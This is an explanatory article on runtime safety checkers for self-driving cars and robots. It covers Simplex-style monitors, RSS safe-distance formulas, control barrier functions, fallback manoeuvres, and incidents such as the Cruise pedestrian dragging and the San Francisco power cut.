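The proof that this procedure always produces a safe action is short. It can return only the first plan, the second plan or the checker's own action, and it returns a plan only if that plan has passed the check. The proof relies on three assumptions:

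- The check is sound, so every action it accepts really does satisfy the safety constraints. It may reject some safe actions.
- A safe action is always available. The vehicle must start in a state where the checker can act safely, and each safe action must lead to another such state. A car that is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle doesn't meet this condition.
- The checker is operating within its valid domain. For a checker that uses lidar, this means the air must be clear enough for the laser pulses to reach an obstacle and return.

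The proof doesn't show how often these assumptions hold on a real road. Replanning also takes time, so the checker has to request a new plan before the last moment when braking would work.

A checker protects only against the dangers that its constraints describe. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget. A Simplex-style checker that monitored only local driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its 108 trips, the same as with no checker. A checker that also predicted the trip's progress raised this to 73% and roughly halved restricted-area violations. Some of these faults matter for safety as well, because a restricted area on a real road could be a street that firefighters have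 closed.

### Perception Simplex

The original Simplex design assumes that the checker has correct information about the machine's state. In a self-driving car, the failure often happens earlier, when the software fails to detect an obstacle. A checker that relies on the same list of detected objects would then approve a plan to drive straight into it.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the checker its own way of detecting obstacles. The checker uses a conventional algorithm that compares lidar points from the ground upwards and marks an obstacle where the slope between them changes by more than 10 degrees. The algorithm doesn't need to identify the object, so the changing classifications in the Tempe crash would not have affected it. Because the algorithm has no trained weights, the researchers could also work out how tall an object must be to be detected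 at each distance.

This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle. For an object 0.75 m high, the limit in simulation was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), at which the car needs about 21 m to stop. The calculation allowed 10 ms for processing, but the measured worst case for detecting and responding to an obstacle was about 48 ms, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s.

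Bad weather has a much larger effect. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, so the simulated lidar's 100 m range would fall to 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog. The speed limit in haze would drop to about 12 m/s. In dense fog there is no guarantee at any speed, because the algorithm needs a ground point in front of the obstacle and the lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 m away.

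The researchers ran 2,400 simulations with eight starting speeds and ten distances to a stationary vehicle. In a third of the runs, they removed the vehicle from the learned detector's output. At the three speeds below the limit, the car with the checker had the same results as an ideal car that braked from the start. Above the limit, it had more collisions than the ideal car.

They also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected those too. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. Finding no misses among that many independent obstacles would support a miss rate below about one in 2,500 at 95%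 confidence, but the evidence here is weaker because many of the obstacles were the same vehicle in successive frames.

The checker brakes only for obstacles that the doer has missed. If the doer detects a deer and drives into it anyway, the checker doesn't intervene, because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another car and the checker can't compare the two. The design therefore doesn't guard against bad plans, and it fails the malicious-doer test.

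The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It would not have applied in Tempe, both because the pedestrian was crossing the road and because Uber's car was travelling at about 20 m/s. Earlier braking could still have reduced the impact speed.

### Letting the checker use learned outputs

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake hard for a parked car that the vehicle would pass safely. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by giving the checker the lane positions that the learned software detects. Designers usually avoid such a connection because it can carry a fault from the learned software to the checker.

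Bansal and colleagues allow a checker to use the output of a learned function if that function is independent of the one the checker monitors. In their model, lane detection and obstacle detection are independent because neither uses the other's output. If only the obstacle detector fails, the lane positions are still correct, and the checker can still catch the missed obstacle.

The checker can't use learned functions upstream of the obstacle detector. Suppose a neural network cleans up the lidar data before the detector receives it, and accidentally removes a pedestrian. The detector will miss the pedestrian, and so will a checker that uses the cleaned data. The paper also excludes functions downstream of the detector, because connecting them to the checker would create a loop that its analysis doesn't cover.

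Using lane positions increases the risk if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let *a* be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to unsafe driving, *b* the probability that an unchecked obstacle fault does, and *c* the probability that a lane fault misleads the checker. When both detectors have failed, the probability of unsafe driving is:

- *a* + *b* − *ab* with no checker
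- *a* with Perception Simplex
- *a* + *bc* − *abc* with Synergistic Simplex.

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* and *c* are both 0.5, these come to 60%, 20% and 40%. The paper calls the extra risk marginal, but with these illustrative values it doubles. The formal guarantee is unchanged only because it never covered lane faults.

The independence of the two functions is also doubtful in the tested system, because lane positions and obstacle detections both come from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end model. The paper's definition requires only that neither function feeds the other, so both can depend on the same earlier layers of a network. A fault in those layers could hide an obstacle and move a lane line at the same time. This common-cause failure would affect the checker much as using an upstream output would.

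### What the simulations found

The main tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. To imitate the learned driver missing an obstacle, the researchers recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
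|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

None of the designs hit the obstacle in the next lane. Perception Simplex usually made an emergency stop, which ended the run. When the checker had lane positions, it could release the throttle instead of braking, and the share of completed routes rose from 10% to 70%. If the two designs were equally likely to complete a route, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time.

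The collision results are less informative about how often the checker would fail. Ten independent runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The runs also repeated nearly the same scene, so they mainly show that the mechanism works as designed.

TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from the checker, so the researchers tested replanning separately, with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane. It completed the run when the planner started changing lanes before the car reached the point where the checker would brake. The full design, with information passing in both directions, has not yet run in one vehicle, even in simulation.

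The CARLA tests were also easier than ordinary driving. The obstacles were static, there was no other traffic, the weather was clear, and the researchers assumed that the sensors and lane detection worked correctly. The lidar took only two measurements a second, so a car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 5 m between them, and a pedestrian could step into the road in that time.

### Must a checker perceive as much as the driver?

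A checker needs to know what is around the car, and working that out is the task that made learned software necessary. For this reason, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional checker can't have all three of the properties they want at once. It should be verifiable, meaning simple enough to prove correct; tolerant, meaning it intervenes only when necessary; and sensitive enough to prevent collisions in a wide range of normal conditions.

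Falling snow makes it hard to keep a checker simple, because snowflakes reflect lidar pulses. Suppose a simple checker brakes when at least 10% of the lidar points ahead are too close. Heavy snow could make it brake on an empty road, but it would not brake for a motorcycle that accounts for less than 10% of the points. An algorithm that separates snow from solid objects would help with both problems, but it would also make the checker more complex and harder to verify.

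They have the doer supply evidence that its plan is safe, because checking evidence is much easier than finding it. The doer removes the snowflakes from the lidar data and submits the remaining points, which carry the sensor's digital signature so that the doer can't alter them. Each point shows that the laser had a clear path at least as far as that point. The checker confirms that the points all lie beyond the car's stopping distance, span the whole lane, and have no overly large gaps between them.

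If the doer mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, it leaves a gap, so the checker rejects the evidence. The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted that the road was clear despite the confetti, and it rejected the evidence when the cables' points were missing. The researchers proved the checker's code correct. It was 32 lines long, compared with 2,162 for the controller that filtered the snow.

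This works well for checking whether a solid object is within stopping distance, but it has some practical limits. A paper bag leaves the same gap as a rock, a very thin object can fit between the points, and a bug that prevents the doer from producing evidence will stop the car on a clear road. An end-to-end model may be unable to supply suitable evidence.

Simpler perception isn't enough to predict what people will do. In Santa Monica, lidar points could have shown that the lane was clear until the girl emerged from behind the SUV, but no set of points could have shown that nobody was about to run out. A checker can use simpler perception than the driver only if it has a narrower task, such as checking whether the lane is clear now, and the driver remains responsible for everything else.

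Another approach is to accept a more complex monitoring system. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, run several learned perception models and exclude any whose output disagrees too much with the others. A separate monitor checks for objects unlike the training data and, if it finds one, switches the car to a conventional lidar detector. This covers more situations than a simple obstacle check, but models with similar training data can all make the same mistake, and the switch depends on the monitor detecting the unusual object. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises Sha's 2001 argument that a simple and reliable core matters more than the amount of diversity. On that view, the conventional detector is the most valuable part of the design and would do more good as a constant check.

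### False alarms against missed hazards

A checker tests so many plans that even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 20 hours a day, and the checker in each car tests ten plans a second. If each checker wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million, each car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Across the fleet, this happens 720 times a day.

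If the learned driver produces a dangerous plan once in 10,000 hours, the fleet produces two a day. Even if the checker catches both, more than 99% of its interventions are false alarms. If one false braking in 20 leads to a rear-end collision, as in the earlier example for ISO 21448, the checker causes 36 collisions a day and prevents two. The two it prevents might be much more serious, such as hitting a pedestrian at speed. To cause no more collisions than it prevents, the checker could wrongly reject at most one safe plan in 18 million.

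Developers can reduce false alarms by making the checker wait for more evidence. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three successive lidar frames removes brief errors, but at ten frames a second it delays braking by 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m. It also doesn't remove persistent errors, such as those caused by dense spray behind a lorry. Longer waits can be dangerous, as Uber's one-second delay in Tempe showed.

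Developers can also make false alarms less harmful. Synergistic Simplex does this by releasing the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane, since slowing gently is less likely to cause a rear-end collision than an emergency stop. A checker could respond gently to weak evidence and brake hard only when the evidence is strong. But the gentle response has to begin early, because releasing the throttle won't stop a car in time for an obstacle 20 m ahead.

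### What developers disclose

Waymo says its onboard validation layer, which checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, is itself based on AI. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good outcomes, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" for when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

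This lets Waymo check for more than solid objects in the road. Interpreting a police officer's hand signals or an unusual junction takes more than a slope test on lidar points. But engineers can't prove a learned checker correct the way Jackson and colleagues proved their 32 lines. Waymo needs evidence from testing instead, and it is hard to show by testing that rare misses are infrequent enough.

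NVIDIA describes a more conventional approach. Carmakers can use the guardrails in its Halos software beside its Alpamayo end-to-end models. These guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows a modular driving system running beside an end-to-end model. The guardrails send the vehicle's controls either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan.

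Engineers can inspect and test explicit rules more easily than a neural network. But a deterministic rule guarantees only the same output for the same input, and the input may come from a learned detector. Jackson and colleagues point out this problem in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The rules are precise, but systems that apply them use the car's full perception software, which is too complex to verify easily.

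For both approaches, the most useful figure would be how often the checker misses dangerous plans that the learned driver produces. A checker that catches 99% of the dangerous plans engineers write for a test might catch only half of the driver's real mistakes, if those come mostly from scenes that the checker also misreads. It would then cut the risk by half, rather than the hundredfold implied by the test. Developers can estimate the real miss rate by collecting the driver's own mistakes from simulation and road tests and running the checker on them.

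## Rules that define a safe distance or speed

A checker needs a numerical test for each plan. One monitor that Tsai and Hariri tested predicts the vehicle's motion and rejects a command if the distance to another object, the time to collision or the margin to the road's edge would fall below a fixed minimum. Other checkers correct the plan. SafetyNet, described in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), can modify an end-to-end model's trajectory if the trajectory is physically impossible, breaks a traffic rule or is likely to cause a collision.

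Fixed minimums, such as a minimum time to collision, can miss obvious dangers. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it is infinite for two cars travelling one metre apart at the same speed. If the front car braked, the rear car would hit it almost at once. A better rule has to allow for what the other driver might do next.

### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of driving rules, defines a safe distance by assuming limits on how road users accelerate and brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, partly because road testing is so slow. They calculate that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. RSS is meant to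 ensure that a car never causes a crash, but it can't prevent every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from steering into it.

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes only as hard as it has committed to. The required gap depends on three distances:

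- During the reaction time *t*, the rear car starts at speed *v*, accelerates at *a* and travels *vt* + ½*at*².
- It then brakes at *b* from its new speed, *v* + *at*, and travels (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b*.
- The front car brakes at *c* from speed *w* and travels *w*² ÷ 2*c*.

The gap must cover the rear car's two distances minus the front car's:

gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*c*.

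If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Because the front car brakes harder, it is the slower car after their speeds become equal, and the gap then shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so it is enough to compare where the cars stop.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front. The required gap is

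10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m.

If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the third term falls from 55.1 m to 36.75 m, which reduces the gap to 22 m.

When the actual gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once its reaction time has passed, until the gap is safe again. The checker repeats the calculation for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest limit on acceleration. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the same-lane rule prevents collisions within its model of the cars' motion.

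### Choosing the parameters

The proof holds for any parameter values, but it protects a real car only if road users stay within the values chosen. The table shows how much the required gap at 20 m/s changes with the parameters. The last column assumes a lane full of 5 m cars, all at exactly the required gap.

| Rear braking, at least | Front braking, at most | Reaction time | Required gap | Cars per hour |
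|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1.0 s | 36 m | 1,740 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 27 m | 2,250 |
| 6 m/s² | no limit | 0.5 s | 47 m | 1,380 |

In the last row, the front car is treated as already stopped, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. In dense traffic, other drivers also tend to pull into large gaps, and the car behind then has to slow down to restore its distance.

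Weather makes any fixed choice of braking rates harder to defend. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *VLM-CASE* that snow can cut tyre grip by half or more. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on snow while the front car reaches a cleared stretch and brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap rises from 22 m to 59 m. Keeping a 59 m gap on a dry road would waste road space.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, specifies a minimum set of reasonably foreseeable assumptions about how other road users move, which a vehicle's safety model must take into account, but it doesn't set the values. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) write in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that the standard doesn't prescribe how the automated vehicle should behave or how to assess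 conformity, and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another.

Developers still need numbers for the formulas. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) followed the standard and derived limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic, based on how often each behaviour occurred. It left junctions, roundabouts, motorways and hidden road users for later work.

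Without a guarantee that vehicles are safe with each other, two cars can collide if their companies choose different values for a safety rule. Suppose one company's car follows at 40 m because the company assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², but the car ahead, made by another company, brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car is 5 m short of the distance it needs and hits the other at about 6 m/s (14 mph). Both cars might have passed tests in ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues show that two vehicles can each be safe with a common set of reference vehicles and still be unsafe with each other. They propose a stricter criterion that requires a new vehicle to be safe with every vehicle that is safe with the reference set.

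### Side gaps, right of way and hidden road users

RSS has a similar formula for the gap between cars side by side, to prevent reckless cutting in. It assumes that both cars may accelerate towards each other during the reaction time and then brake sideways until they stop drifting. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², each car could drift 0.25 m, so they need half a metre between them plus a small margin. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when the gaps along the road and across it are both too small. Cars that were side by side and drifted too close must then stop drifting, while a car that came too close from behind must brake.

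At junctions, a car with priority can normally assume that others will give way, but "right of way is given, not taken". For example, a car with a green light must still stop for a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has room. Another rule requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing a different one.

The RSS rule for limited visibility requires the car to assume that hidden places may contain road users moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit. The choice of limit greatly affects how fast the car may drive. Suppose a child could step out from behind a parked SUV, 1.5 m to the side of a car's path, and the car reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². If the assumed limit is 1 m/s, a slow walk, the car has 1.5 s before the child reaches its path and can stop in that time from 6 m/s (13 mph). If the limit is 2 m/s, the car has 0.75 s and can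 stop in that time from only 1.5 m/s (3 mph). The Waymo car in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph. Whether RSS would have allowed that depends on how fast a hidden child near a school could reasonably be expected to move.

### Control barrier functions

RSS is specific to driving. Control barrier functions are a more general method, which engineers have also applied to drones and walking robots. They choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays within its limit if *h* never decreases when it is at zero. Some later methods applied this condition everywhere, which is stricter than necessary, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*. A robot under such a rule could never move closer to anything. The modern condition lets *h* fall,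 but more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest form, it is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*,

where the constant *γ* sets how quickly *h* may fall.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them, then *h* = *d* − 0.5, and the condition becomes

approach speed ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5).

With *γ* = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m away, 1 m/s at 1.5 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. If a sensor error lets it get to 0.4 m, *h* is negative and the robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster.

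The filter makes the smallest change to the planner's command that satisfies the condition. Suppose the robot is 1.5 m away and the planner proposes moving towards the person at 1.5 m/s and sideways at 0.5 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. It finds this correction by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in simulation, and reports that related controllers have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

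A larger *γ* lets the robot approach faster but requires it to brake harder. To follow the limit exactly, the robot must decelerate at *γ* times its speed. At 2 m/s, this is 2 m/s² with *γ* = 1 and 8 m/s² with *γ* = 4, so a robot that can brake at only 3 m/s² would overshoot with the larger value. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses one parameter to set how aggressively its filter intervenes.

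Sometimes no command satisfies all the conditions. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must stop when it is 1.5 m away and reverse at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, but it can't reverse if there is a wall behind it. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives ways to check in advance where safety conditions and motor limits conflict, but only for systems with linear equations of motion. For other systems, designers need another way to show that a safe command always exists, or a fallback for when it doesn't.

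A filter can also prevent a robot from reaching its goal. If a person stands directly between the robot and its goal, the smallest correction removes the forward motion without adding any sideways motion, so the robot waits until the person moves. The planner has to find a way round, because the filter only limits the planner's commands. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and cases in which the robot repeats the same loop.

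### Tests with learned software

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to a learned policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, and cameras and a depth sensor locate it. Software then encloses the obstacle and the arm's gripper in separate ellipsoids, which the filter keeps apart. On a benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes, adding the filter raised the share without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%, and the robot also completed more tasks.

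Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if perception is accurate and the ellipsoids completely enclose both objects. Even so, 22% of the episodes involved a collision. The proof covers only the gripper and one obstacle, so the rest of the arm could still hit something. The software also discards the farthest 20% of an obstacle's measured points to remove noise, which could cut off a real part, such as a handle.

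Another approach, *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), makes the filter more cautious when the learned policy is less confident. In preliminary experiments on F1TENTH, a platform of one-tenth-scale racing cars, it matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter inside the operational design domain and the safety of the most conservative one outside it. The method works only if the policy is less confident in situations it handles less well.

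Yang and colleagues adjust the safety limits to the weather. Every two seconds, a vision-language model classifies the road surface, weather and light from a camera image. Software converts these labels into estimates of grip and visibility, which set limits based on RSS. A conventional controller then drives the car within those limits. The car completed every trial in the CARLA simulator. The only road-surface labels are dry, wet and snow, so black ice has no label. If the model classifies snow as wet, the limits will allow speeds too high for the actual grip. At 20 m/s, the car travels 40 m between classifications.

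### Wrong inputs and broken assumptions

Even a small perception error changes the required gap. In the 22 m example, if the checker measures the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20, the required gap falls to 17 m. If it misses the front car, it requires no gap. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) points out that checks based on a learned system's own predictions of other vehicles have the same limitations as those predictions.

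Other road users can also exceed the assumed limits. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes could stop it. If it stops almost instantly, a car following at 22 m could hit it at about 17 m/s (39 mph) in the worst case, even though the following car kept the required distance. RSS also lets a driver assume that the car ahead has kept its own safe distance. If that car swerves around a stopped vehicle at the last moment, the driver behind may hit the stopped vehicle without breaking any rules. RSS assigns responsibility for many crashes, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find no clear answer in this case.

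*ScenePilot* (2026) notes that steering may prevent a crash when braking can't. At 20 m/s, braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 33 m, but moving 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second, during which the car travels 20 m forward. A car whose safety checker can only brake will hit some obstacles it could have steered around. To steer safely, the checker must also confirm that the space beside the car is empty, and on snow, braking and steering draw on the same limited grip.

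## Fallback after a failure

When a checker rejects a plan, the vehicle can often brake briefly and continue its trip, but after a computer or sensor fails, it may be unable to finish the trip. In that case, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach its minimal risk condition.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the J3016 definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Another stopping place might be much safer.

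### Five degrees of failure

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, sorted failures into five "degraded states" according to how much driving ability the car had left. A filing by Cruise (2024) reproduces them:

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Something harmless for now | Works until the end of the shift, then goes for service |
| DS2 | Part of a safety system, though the car can still drive and carry out a fallback | Finishes the trip, under stricter driving limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
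| DS3 | Something that puts normal driving or the fallback at risk | Pulls over at the roadside, parks and switches on its hazard lights |
| DS4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually under a backup system and steers out of places such as junctions before stopping |
| DS5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Stricter limits might mean a lower top speed or no turns across oncoming traffic. Hard braking for an imminent collision is a separate response that a car may need in any of these states.

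A car with a more serious failure tends to stop in a worse place, because it can reach fewer places with less working equipment. If it loses its view behind and to the right, it can still brake, but it can't confirm that the lane on that side is empty. If its backup brakes are half as strong as the main ones, it needs twice the distance to stop and has to slow down early. Without powered steering, it can't pull over. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway, which might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which might halt immediately.

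The software that chooses the response to a failure needs an up-to-date list of which components still work. One blown fuse could disable both a side camera and a steering motor, which would rule out a manoeuvre that either fault alone might allow.

### Losing the main computer on a motorway

Suppose a driverless car is in the middle lane of a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when its main computer freezes. With the delays in the earlier hardware example, the backup computer takes control after 160 ms. The car travels about 5 m in that time, and its steering and brakes still need instructions. One solution is for the main computer to send a stopping path with every ordinary plan, so that the backup already has one when it takes over.

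The backup computer in this example has fewer sensors and can detect a stationary object only 60 m ahead. If it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², the highest speed *v* from which it can stop in that distance satisfies

0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ 12 = 60,

which gives 24 m/s (86 km/h). The car is travelling faster than that, so it has to slow down before it does anything else. It then crosses the slow lane to the hard shoulder.

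| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and handover | 0.16 s | 5 m |
| Slowing to 24 m/s at 2 m/s² | 3 s | 81 m |
| Crossing the slow lane to the hard shoulder | 12 s | 288 m |
| Braking to a stop at 3 m/s² | 8 s | 96 m |
| Total | about 23 s | 470 m |

Once it has stopped, the car applies its parking brake, switches on its hazard lights and alerts remote staff.

Stopping in the middle lane at 4 m/s² would take less than 8 seconds. Driving 15 seconds longer to stop elsewhere gives the backup computer more time to fail, but if it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the added probability is only about 4 in 100 million. If the car instead stands in the middle lane for 20 minutes and 1,200 vehicles an hour approach it, 400 drivers have to avoid it. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to, the probability of a crash is about 0.4%, roughly 100,000 times the added probability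 that the backup computer fails.

This comparison leaves out the risk of changing lanes. If the backup computer has no view to the side and rear, that risk may be the largest, and stopping in the lane becomes the better choice. Stopping quickly in the lane, as Cruise's cars did in DS5, suits a 25 mph street much better than a motorway.

### The Cruise dragging incident

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had stopped partway across a crosswalk. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and published a redacted version of Exponent's report.

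The car's software commanded braking only a quarter of a second before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. Braking at that moment would have left no time to recognise her first, so the car needed to anticipate the danger. It had been tracking her and the other vehicle, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but its planning software did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other.

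The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and began to move again 0.05 seconds later. Exponent traced this to the software misjudging where the car had hit the pedestrian. The collision detector relied on lidar-tracked object positions from just before impact, when the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. It located her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane.

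The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

A Cruise robotaxi that was dragging a pedestrian stopped because its software misdiagnosed a fault. The car's left rear wheel was on her leg and turned at a different speed from the others, which the software interpreted as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to a law firm's report for Cruise quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024). The car entered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after impact and stopped three seconds later. Without the misdiagnosis, it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

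Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. In ISO 21448's terms, the fallback had a functional insufficiency. Pulling over is still driving, so the car must detect people at least as reliably as normal driving requires. This is harder after a collision, because a person may be too close to the car or too far underneath it for the sensors to detect.

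Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because its stranded cars had drawn so much criticism for blocking traffic. Cruise later recalled the software and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

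### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote staff are useful when a car can wait for an answer. Waymo's staff get live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. They can use these to judge whether a traffic light is out or to suggest a way round an obstruction. They can also call an ambulance or send someone to move the car.

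Remote staff can't act in time to prevent a sudden collision, as in Santa Monica. In the Cruise case, they connected within about five seconds of the impact, over a slightly delayed video link, by which time the car was already pulling over. They also see only what the cameras show and can do nothing if the connection fails.

Remote staff also have to pass on what they learn. Koopman found no indication that Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, contacted the emergency services. A bystander called 911. One remote operator had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. But the first company-wide message that the car had dragged her came more than six hours later, from an engineer who had looked at the remote centre's data.

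### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power cut. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in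 smaller power cuts.

A team that copes easily on an ordinary day can still fall behind. Suppose 20 people support 1,000 robotaxis and take 30 seconds to answer each request, so together they can answer 2,400 an hour. Normally each car makes one request every two hours, so the fleet makes 500 an hour and about four of the 20 people are busy at any time.

A power cut raises the rate of requests for help to three an hour per moving car, so the fleet of 1,000 cars starts making 3,000 requests an hour and the queue grows. Stopped cars make no new requests, so the queue levels off when 200 cars are standing still, each waiting five minutes, and the other 800 are making 2,400 requests an hour. At six requests an hour per moving car, 600 cars stand still and each waits 15 minutes. Stopped cars also block junctions, which may cause other cars to ask for help.

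This is a common-cause failure at the scale of a fleet, because every car's fallback depends on the same staff. A test with one car at one dark junction wouldn't reveal the problem, since that car would get its answer in seconds. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the event that made cars need help could also have cut them off from it. Waymo attributes the problem to the number of requests and doesn't mention the networks in its account.

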